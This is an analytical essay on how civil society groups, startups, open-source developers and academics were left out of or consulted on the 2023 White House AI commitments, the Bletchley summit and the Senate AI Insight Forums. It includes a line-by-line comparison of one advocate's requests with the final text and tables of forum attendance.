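# Civil society, smaller firms and academics in the AI agreements of 2023: who was left out, and whether it mattered

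## What was agreed in 2023, and four ways of being left out

In 2023 the US and UK governments settled their first safety terms for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in talks with the companies that build it. Most were voluntary commitments, which are promises that companies publish by agreement with a government and that carry no legal penalty of their own. For example, the companies promised to test their models before releasing them. The few companies involved, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, were called the "leading labs" because they built the most capable models of the day.

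Unions, rights groups, startups, open-source programmers and university researchers complained, in various forms, that a handful of companies were helping to set the terms of their own oversight while the people who would live or compete under those terms were absent. Officials in Washington and London pointed to meetings they had held with some of these critics. The dispute is therefore mainly about when officials listened, and whether what they heard could still change the text of an agreement.

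Much of the argument depends on the phrase "frontier AI". The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models at the time. The models that fit this definition change as the technology advances, and the frontier models of 2023 are now old.

### The year in order

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The governments' talks with companies began in earnest the following spring.

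- 4 May: Vice President Kamala Harris received four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The only other participants on the White House list were officials. The same readout described the meeting as part of a wider effort to engage advocates, researchers and civil rights organisations.
- 24 May: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the British counterpart to that meeting. They discussed, among other things, voluntary steps the labs were considering, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
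- 21 July: President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The firms had worked on them with the White House for ten weeks, as Shivaram (2023), in *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR.
- 12 September: Eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action".
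- 13 September: Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the first of a series of AI Insight Forums. Technology executives, civil rights groups and labour leaders spoke to senators behind closed doors, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, reported.
- 30 October: Biden signed an executive order on AI, which used a wartime production law to make companies give the government safety test results.
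- 1 and 2 November: The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a pact to keep deliberating about safe AI. By the close, governments and companies had also agreed to work together on testing models before and after release, the UK Government announced.

These events produced different kinds of outcome, which matters when someone claims to have been left out. Companies signed the July and September commitments, and states signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Senate forums had no text to sign, because Schumer meant them to inform later legislation. He had argued in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* that ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, would be too slow for a technology that changes so fast.

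### Why the companies came first

Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, gave the American reasons to the Washington AI Network (2024): the private sector had invented modern AI, the government lacked the power to compel some of the disclosures people wanted, and the president's staff had decided early that they would fall behind if they worked at the government's normal speed. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were then testing their models, that the companies had given Britain privileged access to them, and that it made little sense to legislate for something "we don't yet fully understand".

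Critics accepted only some of this. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the summit, complained that American technology companies were shaping the agenda, but called their involvement a boon because rules were unlikely to work without their consent. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's picture of AI as unintelligible "overly bleak" and said that it ignored years of research on the technology's social and ethical risks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that officials struggle to understand AI, so they rely on the people who developed it or invested in it, who often have ties to the main suppliers.

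The official reasons are good reasons to include the companies, but they do much less to explain why nobody else should see a draft. Speed comes closest to explaining it, since every extra reader adds delay. But the White House found time to consult twenty other governments on the July commitments before announcing them, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the announcement.

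### The people who complained

"Civil society" here means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as unions, rights groups, consumer groups and charities. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak two days before the Bletchley summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the British Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Amnesty International among the signatories. These groups speak for people affected by AI systems, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm or borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode.

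Startups are businesses, so they fall outside civil society, and their grievance is commercial. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that established firms can "game" such agreements to their own benefit while "the newcomers don't have a say". A rule that is a negligible expense for a large company can force a ten-person firm to drop its product.

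Open-source developers overlap with startups but have a separate concern. Many of them release or adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. No single company controls how people use such a model after its release, so safety rules written for companies that control their models fit it badly. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that Biden's executive order could have "huge repercussions" for open-source AI and open science.

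Academics are the hardest group to classify, because they wanted different things. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted voices in the talks "that don't have a profit motive", which is an argument for including academics and unions alike. Mittelstadt wanted regulation sooner. Other researchers had signed the statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak quoted that statement with approval, and those who signed it had little reason to complain that the summit had neglected their subject.

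The critics disagreed about remedies too. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, feared that attention to distant dangers would crowd out harms already under way, and she wanted a longer list of risks. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had begun to doubt the risk-based approach itself, because the companies' eagerness to sign up to it had "set off red flags". She wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights instead. On openness, some critics agreed with a senior scientist at one of the leading labs. The Mozilla Foundation published a separate letter on 31 October calling for openness as well as safety in AI, and its signatories included Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta.

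Objecting to the process also did not commit anyone to a particular view of the outcome. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, refused to attend Schumer's forum and called it a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He was also co-sponsoring a bill to make companies obtain licences for high-risk AI systems. Jalonick and O'Brien noted that Microsoft had endorsed the idea of licensing and IBM opposed it. All this makes it risky to treat "the excluded" as one constituency. Giving a union a seat does nothing for a startup, and may harm it if the union asks for audits that the startup cannot afford.

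### Capture, consultation and a drafting role

The critics' most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are turned, by design or by habit, to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Brainrot* (2026) defines the term similarly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture in the broad sense as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition the commitments of 2023 were captured, but so was every law that a union or a charity helped to improve. The narrower definition is more useful because some cases don't meet it. Someone who alleges capture must show that the rules favour the industry over the public, and a photograph of chief executives at the White House is not enough to show this.

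In *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) similarly treat industry participation as an important part of policymaking that can sometimes lead to capture. They interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies exert influence in the United States, and 15 named agenda-setting, the most common answer. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a measurement of what happened, but these answers suggest looking for influence well before an agreement is signed.

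The second distinction, between consultation and a drafting role, matters even more. Consultation means asking people for their views while others draft the text and make the decision. A drafting role means seeing a text before it is settled and being able to change it. The *Code of Good Practice for Civil Participation in the Decision-Making Process* (2019), written by the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, sets out four rising levels of participation, which are information, consultation, dialogue and partnership. According to the code, the authorities initiate a consultation and choose its themes, and co-drafting appears only under partnership.

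The seven companies had ten weeks of joint work on the July 2023 commitments, while civil rights and union leaders had only listening sessions. Before Bletchley, the British government held a roundtable with civil society groups, partnered on four official workshops and took questions from the public on social media. It said the workshops would feed into its planning, but all of this was still only consultation.

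Groups that are only consulted can still influence an agreement. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that one of the July promises, to publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, was a big idea that came from civil society. If that is right, a group that did not help draft the text still got something it wanted into it. But such a group cannot defend its idea when someone proposes to weaken the wording.

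### Four stages

The Conference of INGOs divides political decisions into seven steps, from the first idea to the revision of a policy. For agreements as short and quick as those of 2023, four stages are enough. Who chose the problems? Who could change the draft? Who was present for the talks? Who could sign, and who can check whether the signatories keep their word? An invented case shows how the answers can differ from one stage to the next. Suppose a transport ministry is negotiating safety terms with three makers of driverless taxis.

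**Setting the agenda** means deciding which problems and remedies the talks will cover, before anyone drafts the text. Suppose the ministry and the makers meet in January and agree that the talks will be about collisions. In February the ministry invites the taxi drivers' union, whose members expect to lose their jobs. The union can speak for as long as it likes about collisions, but it can't raise job losses.

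This complaint applies to the Bletchley summit. The UK Government chose to concentrate on two dangers, the misuse of powerful models and the loss of human control over them. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, saying it wanted to avoid duplicating work already under way. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which campaign groups were well placed to influence AI regulation in late 2022, but the push to regulate frontier models soon settled on "guardrails" against the riskiest actors and actions.

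**Drafting the text** turns general aims into duties, and a group can be consulted without having any part in it. A cyclists' association sends the ministry a careful paper asking that the makers report near misses as well as crashes. Officials sincerely thank the association, then spend two months exchanging drafts with the makers. The cyclists first read the text on the day the minister announces it, and it does not include near misses.

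**Being in the room** matters because bargains change at the last minute. An association of blind passengers has seen the taxi draft and won a clause requiring every car to announce its location aloud. At the final meeting, which only officials and makers attend, one maker says that the feature will delay its launch by a year. Those present drop the clause, not knowing that a simple phone app would have served the same purpose.

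Presence is also the easiest of the four to mistake for influence. Scientific American reported that eleven organisations that had attended Bletchley released an open letter after the declaration, protesting that the summit had overlooked harms such as discrimination and economic displacement.

The last way is to be left out of **signing the agreement or checking compliance**. A cooperative with forty driverless cars already meets every term of the taxi agreement, but the ministry lets only the three large makers sign, and the city's airport then admits only signatories. Each maker counts its own collisions, and when a university laboratory that studies crashes asks for the records, the agreement gives it no right to see them because it is an outsider.

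A company can also sign an agreement without helping to draft it. The eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 accepted almost the same text that the first seven had announced in July. Buchanan said outsiders could check compliance because the companies publish their test reports, which anyone can read and use to hold the firms to their promises. But the companies write those reports, and Shivaram observed on the day of the July announcement that there was no developed system for holding a company to account if it broke its promises.

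## The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven companies that gathered at the White House on 21 July 2023 had agreed to eight promises. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets them out at length, in the version for the eight companies that joined in September. Each company undertook to:

- have its own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous abilities and flaws, a practice called red-teaming;
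- work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models (another name for their trained parameters) against hackers and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
- develop watermarks or similar tools that let users recognise sound and images made by AI;
- publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including its effects on fairness and bias;
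- give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises vary a lot in how much they require. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on its new model, but it is much harder to say what would count as breaking a promise to help with climate change.

### Who wrote the text

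According to the White House (2023), Vice President Harris, her officials and the four chief executives met on 4 May to discuss how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate whether the systems are safe and effective, and how to secure them against attackers. The July commitments covered all three, through public reports, red-teaming and the protection of model weights. On 4 May, officials also listed civil rights, privacy and jobs among the things that AI put at risk. The commitments covered discrimination and privacy chiefly as subjects for testing and research, and jobs only through a general promise to support training that would help students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI".

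The fullest public account of the drafting is *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy. According to the profile, officials told the four companies in May to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies to draft a document of what they might agree to. The companies therefore appear to have made the first proposals.

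Neither side appears to have published a draft, and it is not publicly known who wrote the first full version, which company amended it or what the parties dropped. In August, the Associated Press asked Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, whether any of the commitments had been harder to get than others. She named none, but replied that the realities of the market limit how far individual companies can go (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards ...*, 2023). She may have been tactfully saying that the companies had refused something.

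The companies' records could one day show who drafted which parts of the commitments. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, later asked all fifteen signatories and Apple for their communications with the Biden administration, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. But Jordan was looking for evidence of pressure to censor content, so even a full reply might contain little about the drafting.

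The companies had plenty of contact with officials. After the meeting on 4 May, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, according to the announcement archived by AGORA. By 9 June, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, had said on a podcast that the companies were stepping forward with commitments "that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). When Biden announced the deal, he thanked the executives for taking the time "to come back again and again", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

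The eight companies that signed on 12 September received a slightly different text. The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied its promises about particular models only to future models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which it defined by a list of models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Those promises would have required almost nothing of a company like Salesforce, which could release its best model yet and still fall short of GPT-4. The September version covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A new sentence also recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, which suits a chipmaker such as Nvidia.

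The wording therefore changed within eight weeks, though it is not public whether the White House or the new signatories asked for this. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research and campaign group, objected that the July version of the same clause left out systems that companies were already selling. It argued that if the precautions were a good idea, the companies should apply them to those products too, according to Help Net Security's *US companies commit to safe, transparent AI development*. The September clause still left out existing products. Including them would have burdened the companies more than the change that was made, so the comparison does not prove that officials ignored AlgorithmWatch because it was an outsider.

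### The listening sessions

While Reed's office and the companies worked on the text, the administration held three meetings with people from outside the leading labs.

On 20 June Biden met eight experts in San Francisco. They included campaigners, academics and educators, according to a list published by MeriTalk, a government technology news service. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Rob Reich and Fei-Fei Li taught at Stanford University. Jim Steyer ran Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents on what their children watch and use. A White House official said the same day that colleagues were already working to secure commitments from leading AI companies.

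On 30 June, eleven union officials, including representatives of the Teamsters, the United Auto Workers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told the administration about employers who used AI to track the pace of work, according to the White House. They said these tools were often inaccurate and raised stress. They asked that workers keep access to good jobs and take part in decisions about how employers use AI.

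On 12 July, nine days before the announcement, Harris met ten leaders of rights, labour and consumer groups. According to the White House summary, they described older people cheated by AI-enabled scams, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them.

No published account of the three meetings suggests that any of these people saw the draft. The administration's own wording is better evidence. On 21 July it announced that it had "consulted on the voluntary commitments" with the twenty other governments. In the same document, which AGORA reproduces, it described the meeting of 12 July as one held "to discuss risks related to AI". If civil society had been consulted on the text, an administration that wanted credit for listening would surely have said so. Still, this is an inference from silence, and an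 official could have described the draft to somebody by telephone.

The White House never specified whether it sent the twenty governments the full text or only described it, or whether any of them changed it. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out that the European Union was missing from the list of governments, according to Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site. Four EU member states were on the list.

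Reed, whose office put the document together, attended the chief executives' meeting on 4 May, but the White House did not name him among the officials who met the unions or the rights groups. Other senior staff did join Harris on 12 July. Prabhakar attended all four meetings, so at least one senior official heard from everybody, but it is not known what she passed on to Reed's office.

Some campaigners reached Reed by another route. In the spring he met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped set up in 2018. Reed said afterwards that the meeting had hardened his belief that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) would shake the foundations of American life, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. He had also worked with Steyer's organisation, Common Sense Media, from 2015 to 2020, according to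 its *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Harris and Steyer were then both among the eight in San Francisco. So civil society had some influence on how the man in charge saw the problem. But this access rested partly on old acquaintance, and it gave campaigners no say over the wording of the July commitments.

### What Alexandra Reeve Givens asked for

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) published what its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told Harris on 12 July, so her requests can be compared with the final text line by line. She made two general points and proposed steps in three areas. The table separates these into eleven requests.

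| What Givens asked the administration to do | Is it in the eight commitments? |
|---|---|
| Keep acting on the harms that AI already causes, as well as on generative AI and long-term risks | Partly. Companies promise to test for bias and to research it, but the testing covers only future models |
| Reject the idea that tackling harm holds back innovation | No, though Harris took the same view at the meeting |
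| Set one policy for how the federal government develops, buys, uses and funds AI | No |
| Let no agency buy an AI tool without rigorous checks for safety, efficacy, discrimination and privacy | No. Companies promise tests of their own, with no link to government purchases |
| Give agencies the structures and resources to meet these duties | No |
| Issue a directive against discrimination by AI in federal and federally funded programmes | No |
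| Give law enforcement more resources against AI fraud | No, though watermarks may make some frauds harder |
| Consider rules for AI that hires and manages staff in the federal workforce and at federal contractors | No |
| Make sure that international agreements do not undermine AI laws at home | No |
| Shape what private companies do now, through agencies' guidance and enforcement | Partly. The commitments try to shape what companies do, but without enforcement |
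| Set up a task force and shared technical infrastructure for enforcement agencies | No |

Nine of Givens's eleven proposals are absent from the commitments, and two appear in a weaker form. It would be unfair to read this as a snub, because almost all of them called for action by the government, such as reforming federal purchasing, which Amazon and OpenAI can't promise to do.

The administration was already acting on some of Givens's requests outside the commitments. Officials had announced on 4 May that the president's budget office would issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that Givens was "thrilled" by the attention to current problems in the executive order of 30 October. One example was an instruction to the housing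 secretary to investigate whether automated screening could break housing law. It is impossible to tell whether her remarks in July influenced the order, but any influence from the listening sessions is more likely to appear there than in the commitments.

The comparison is more useful as evidence of what the meeting was for. On 21 July Givens praised red-teaming, information sharing and openness about risks as "essential elements of achieving AI safety", and called for enforceable measures to hold companies to account, Common Dreams reported. Nine days earlier, at the meeting with the vice president, she had not mentioned red-teaming or watermarks. She may have known that promises were coming, since Zients had announced them in June. But her remarks read like those of someone who had been asked about AI in general and had a few minutes to answer, and she began by noting that time was short.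 If the White House had sent her the draft and asked what was missing, she would have said something quite different.

### What the critics said, and who was pleased

Linda Griffin, vice president of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, complained most directly about who was left out. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023), she described a "glaring lack of academic and civil society involvement in shaping the White House Commitments". She was also uneasy that large companies had launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, at almost the same time. Mozilla had its own interest in the matter, since Griffin wanted seats for civil society, academics and "mission oriented corporations", and Mozilla describes itself in similar terms.

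Griffin's article is valuable because she went through the promises and proposed changes. She argued that the reports on new models should explain how a company had reduced the risks it found and name someone to contact with concerns. Independent experts should validate the red-teaming, and organisations with experience of watermarking should help to develop it. She also thought the text should have stated how hard watermarking is to do well. A careful reader would make such comments on a draft, but Griffin made them on 11 August, three weeks after the companies had signed. She still called the deal a good, if small, first step.

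Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told the Associated Press that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough." The Macau Daily Times ran the agency's later report as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. Kak wanted a much wider public debate, which she argued would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to" because the results could affect their business models.

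If Kak was right, adding a few campaigners to the July talks would have achieved little, because the companies would have rejected whatever mattered most. Her argument therefore supports legislation after a public debate. Griffin also wanted enforceable rules, but in suggesting edits she assumed that the voluntary text was worth improving.

In Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge to Develop Responsible AI Testing Practices* (2023), Beth Noveck, who teaches there, called the deal "a wasted opportunity" because the government could easily have asked companies to promise that citizens would take part in developing their products. She objected to the lack of that promise rather than to the closed talks, and did not say who should have been at the White House. She too thought the deal was a step in the right direction.

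Two of her colleagues doubted that the companies had given up much. Yakov Bart thought that the agreement merely endorsed what the companies were already doing, and noted that it did not require them to disclose the data used to train models. Tomo Lazovich feared that the participating companies would themselves decide what "safe" means. Bart's point is consistent with what is known of the drafting, since companies asked to suggest their own rules will probably suggest things they already do or are about to do.

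Many campaigners were nonetheless pleased. Givens called the announcement "a welcome step". In its *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), Accountable Tech applauded the administration's leadership but insisted that voluntary safeguards were no substitute for law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) appreciated the effort and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, found the content mixed. But he thought voluntary efforts helped show that adding safeguards "isn't the end of the world or even the end of innovation", as Common Dreams reported.

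Reich and Steyer attended the same listening session with Biden in San Francisco but reacted differently to the deal. Reich called it "a big step forward for AI governance", while Steyer said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after such pledges (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*).

The commitments went much less far than several bills then before Congress, and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) warned that day that opponents of those bills could cite the commitments as a reason to go slowly. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients denied that the administration meant to stop at this first step and said it would need legislation to gain the authority to hold companies accountable and to make their actions last. The commitments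 have no end date, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A stopgap written without civil society could therefore remain in place for as long as Congress failed to act.

### Did the promises have to be made this way?

A good reply to the complaint about exclusion is that a voluntary promise needs the consent of whoever makes it. The White House had no power to order OpenAI to let outsiders attack its models, so a text that OpenAI would not sign would have had no effect, even if many unions approved of it. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection, described the industry as "supercompetitive" and said that the companies would not have come together under other circumstances, according to the Macau Daily Times. He considered it a significant concession to let testers try to break his company's models and then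 to share their methods with rivals. Officials defended the result as what was possible in a month. If ten more organisations had joined the talks with their own demands, one or two companies might have left, and the public would have lost promises that Givens herself thought useful.

This reply is convincing about who should sign. Only a company can bind itself, and the Teamsters had no commitments of their own to make. Each company must therefore also be able to reject the final wording.

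However, the companies could have kept their right to reject the wording even if other outsiders had read it. The White House consulted twenty governments that were not going to sign, and the deal survived. Officials could reasonably answer that governments are used to keeping secrets, whereas a campaign group has every reason to denounce a clause it dislikes in the newspapers. But the White House could have asked a few readers to keep the draft confidential, or published it and taken comments for a fortnight. Griffin's contact point for complaints would have placed little burden on the companies.

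The need for consent explains even less about the agenda, since the White House could ask companies for a promise without their permission. The people who met Harris on 12 July talked about warehouse workers under automated surveillance, and Amazon, a major warehouse operator, was one of the seven signatories. The White House could have asked Amazon for a promise about these workers, and perhaps it did in private. Amazon might well have refused, but if officials had made the refusal public, Congress would have learned something about where a law was needed. Kak's objection is strongest here, because if negotiators leave out whatever the companies are likely to reject, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would not address a problem or it never came up.

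Officials had some reason to hold the talks in private. A company will not publicly explain the gaps in its defences against theft, where its rivals would hear, so the discussion of protecting model weights probably had to be closed. It is harder to see why discussion of watermarks or research on discrimination needed to be confidential.

The 2023 commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies, as O'Brien and Miller noted. The companies were to design the red-teaming themselves, drawing on independent experts. They had agreed to let outsiders test their models, and could just as freely have agreed to let someone else choose those outsiders. The public could at least read what the companies had promised. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the text of the testing framework the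 White House agreed with AI companies in 2026 is not available.

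## The US Senate's closed AI forums

Almost eight weeks after the White House announced its commitments, Chuck Schumer brought leaders of most of the same companies to the Senate. His AI Insight Forums were nine private discussions between 13 September and 6 December 2023, which he hosted with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators were collecting ideas for legislation. Congress can pass a law without companies' consent, so the White House's best reason for working so closely with them did not apply.

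### Why Schumer did not rely on hearings

Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, and he objected that they focus on senators' questions. VentureBeat reported that he wanted experts to talk to one another and look for agreement "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". Only the four hosts could ask questions, according to MeriTalk. Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that Schumer compared the process to the one that had produced the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking.

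The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later gave two more reasons: AI does not fall under any single Senate committee, and they wanted an "unvarnished" discussion among people who seldom meet. The first justifies a joint event, but not a private one. The second is better, since an executive on camera is likely to stick to the company's position. But the first forum began with each guest speaking for three minutes on a topic of their choice, according to Jalonick and O'Brien's *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* warned that prepared remarks by chief executives would do little to help lawmakers explore the issues.

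The Senate continued to hold public hearings alongside the forums. By the end of the week of the first forum, it would have held about a dozen on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). The day before that forum, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at a hearing led by Senator Richard Blumenthal. Anyone could watch the hearing, but it was the closed forum that brought two-thirds of the Senate into one room with the heads of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

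### Who came

More than 60 senators attended the first forum, Schumer said afterwards in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Besides the technology executives, the guests included three union presidents: Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Two civil rights leaders also attended, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of the Latino organisation UnidosUS. The only academic was Deborah Raji, who studies bias in algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley.

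Ars Technica's *Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* (2023) called the guest list "heavily corporate" and included the often repeated figure that 14 of the 22 guests were chief executives. That figure matches the official list only if it covers everyone with the title of chief executive. Nine of the 14 ran technology companies, two ran trade associations and three ran non-profits. Two of the non-profit heads, Wiley and Murguía, were there to speak for civil rights. "Heavily corporate" is still a fair description, because 13 of the 22 guests came from companies or trade associations, counting Bill Gates, formerly of Microsoft.

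The working group later published the guest lists for all nine forums. The table groups guests by the employer listed beside their names and leaves out nine deputies who accompanied guests at the first forum. "Business" includes trade associations, investors and consultancies. "Others" are mostly people from rights groups and think tanks, with a few current and former officials.

| Forum (2023) | Business | Unions | Universities | Others | Total |
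|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening forum, 13 September | 13 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| 2. Innovation, 24 October | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce, 1 November | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses, 1 November | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 5. Elections, 8 November | 5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability, 8 November | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
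| 8. Risks, 6 December | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| 9. National security, 6 December | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| All nine | 70 | 16 | 20 | 59 | 165 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is among the "others" because he came as chair of a non-profit. But Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, did her own count after six forums and found 44 industry guests out of 108, compared with 43 in the table.

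From October onwards, a handful of AI companies no longer dominated the guest list. Business held 59% of the seats at the first forum and 40% at the other eight. The leading labs' share fell much further, from five of 22 seats to eight of 143. Most of the later business guests came from other kinds of company, such as banks, investors, media groups and defence contractors.

The more varied guests of the autumn, however, seem to have spoken to far fewer senators than Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had in September. Besides the hosts, Miller lists two senators who attended at least part of the eighth forum and five who attended the ninth. She may have missed some, and staff also came.

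The numbers are also a poor measure of who got to speak. At the fourth forum, sixteen guests shared two hours. Several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of that time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about banks whose algorithms treat some communities unfairly, but had no time to raise her hand again.

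Miller judged the ninth forum, on national security, to be perhaps the least balanced because of its guests' likely views, although business had a larger share of the seats at three others. Many of the guests who did not work for a company were retired officers, former officials or defence specialists, and she saw only two civil liberties groups and one union as counterweights. Schumer put his first questions to Schmidt, who called for more government spending on military AI.

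### The objections and the replies

In June 2023, before the forums began, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that assesses countries' AI policies, wrote to Schumer about the private AI briefings that senators were already receiving. It supported his aim of bipartisan legislation but told him that "we object to the process you have established", according to VentureBeat. It wanted public hearings and a published record of any risks that senators had identified.

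Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's leadership team, was willing to hear from the industry but objected that the press and public could not watch and that most senators could not ask questions. Axios (2023) quoted her describing the executives at a big round table while "all of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions". She told the Washington Examiner that witnesses at a hearing sometimes take an oath and "senators get to ask them tough questions".

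The second complaint was more serious. Schumer was proudest that every guest at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. That question was easy to agree on, and the show of hands hid a real disagreement, since IBM opposed the licences that other companies favoured. A senator who wanted to press Sam Altman or Arvind Krishna on what their companies would accept had to leave it to the hosts.

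Josh Hawley, who stayed away, thought the whole framework was wrong because it treated the largest companies as a source of wisdom on how to regulate them. He dismissed the inclusion of union and civil rights guests as an attempt to improve appearances, which was unfair to them. Murguía told Axios why she was going: "Too often, our perspective is brought in after something's been developed, designed or written". Senators had already introduced some AI bills, as Jalonick and O'Brien noted, but she could at least speak before the four hosts settled their own recommendations.

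Other senators defended Schumer, including some who are usually hostile to large companies. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas. Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, called Warren's objection "odd" and said that elected members could hear everybody and then make up their own minds. Rounds pointed out that the guests were competitors with different views. Young asked the critics to name someone who should have been invited but was not. The campaign group Fight for the Future had already called for more organisations representing Black, disabled and queer people, and more than 70 artists who use generative AI had written to Schumer asking to be heard, Axios reported.

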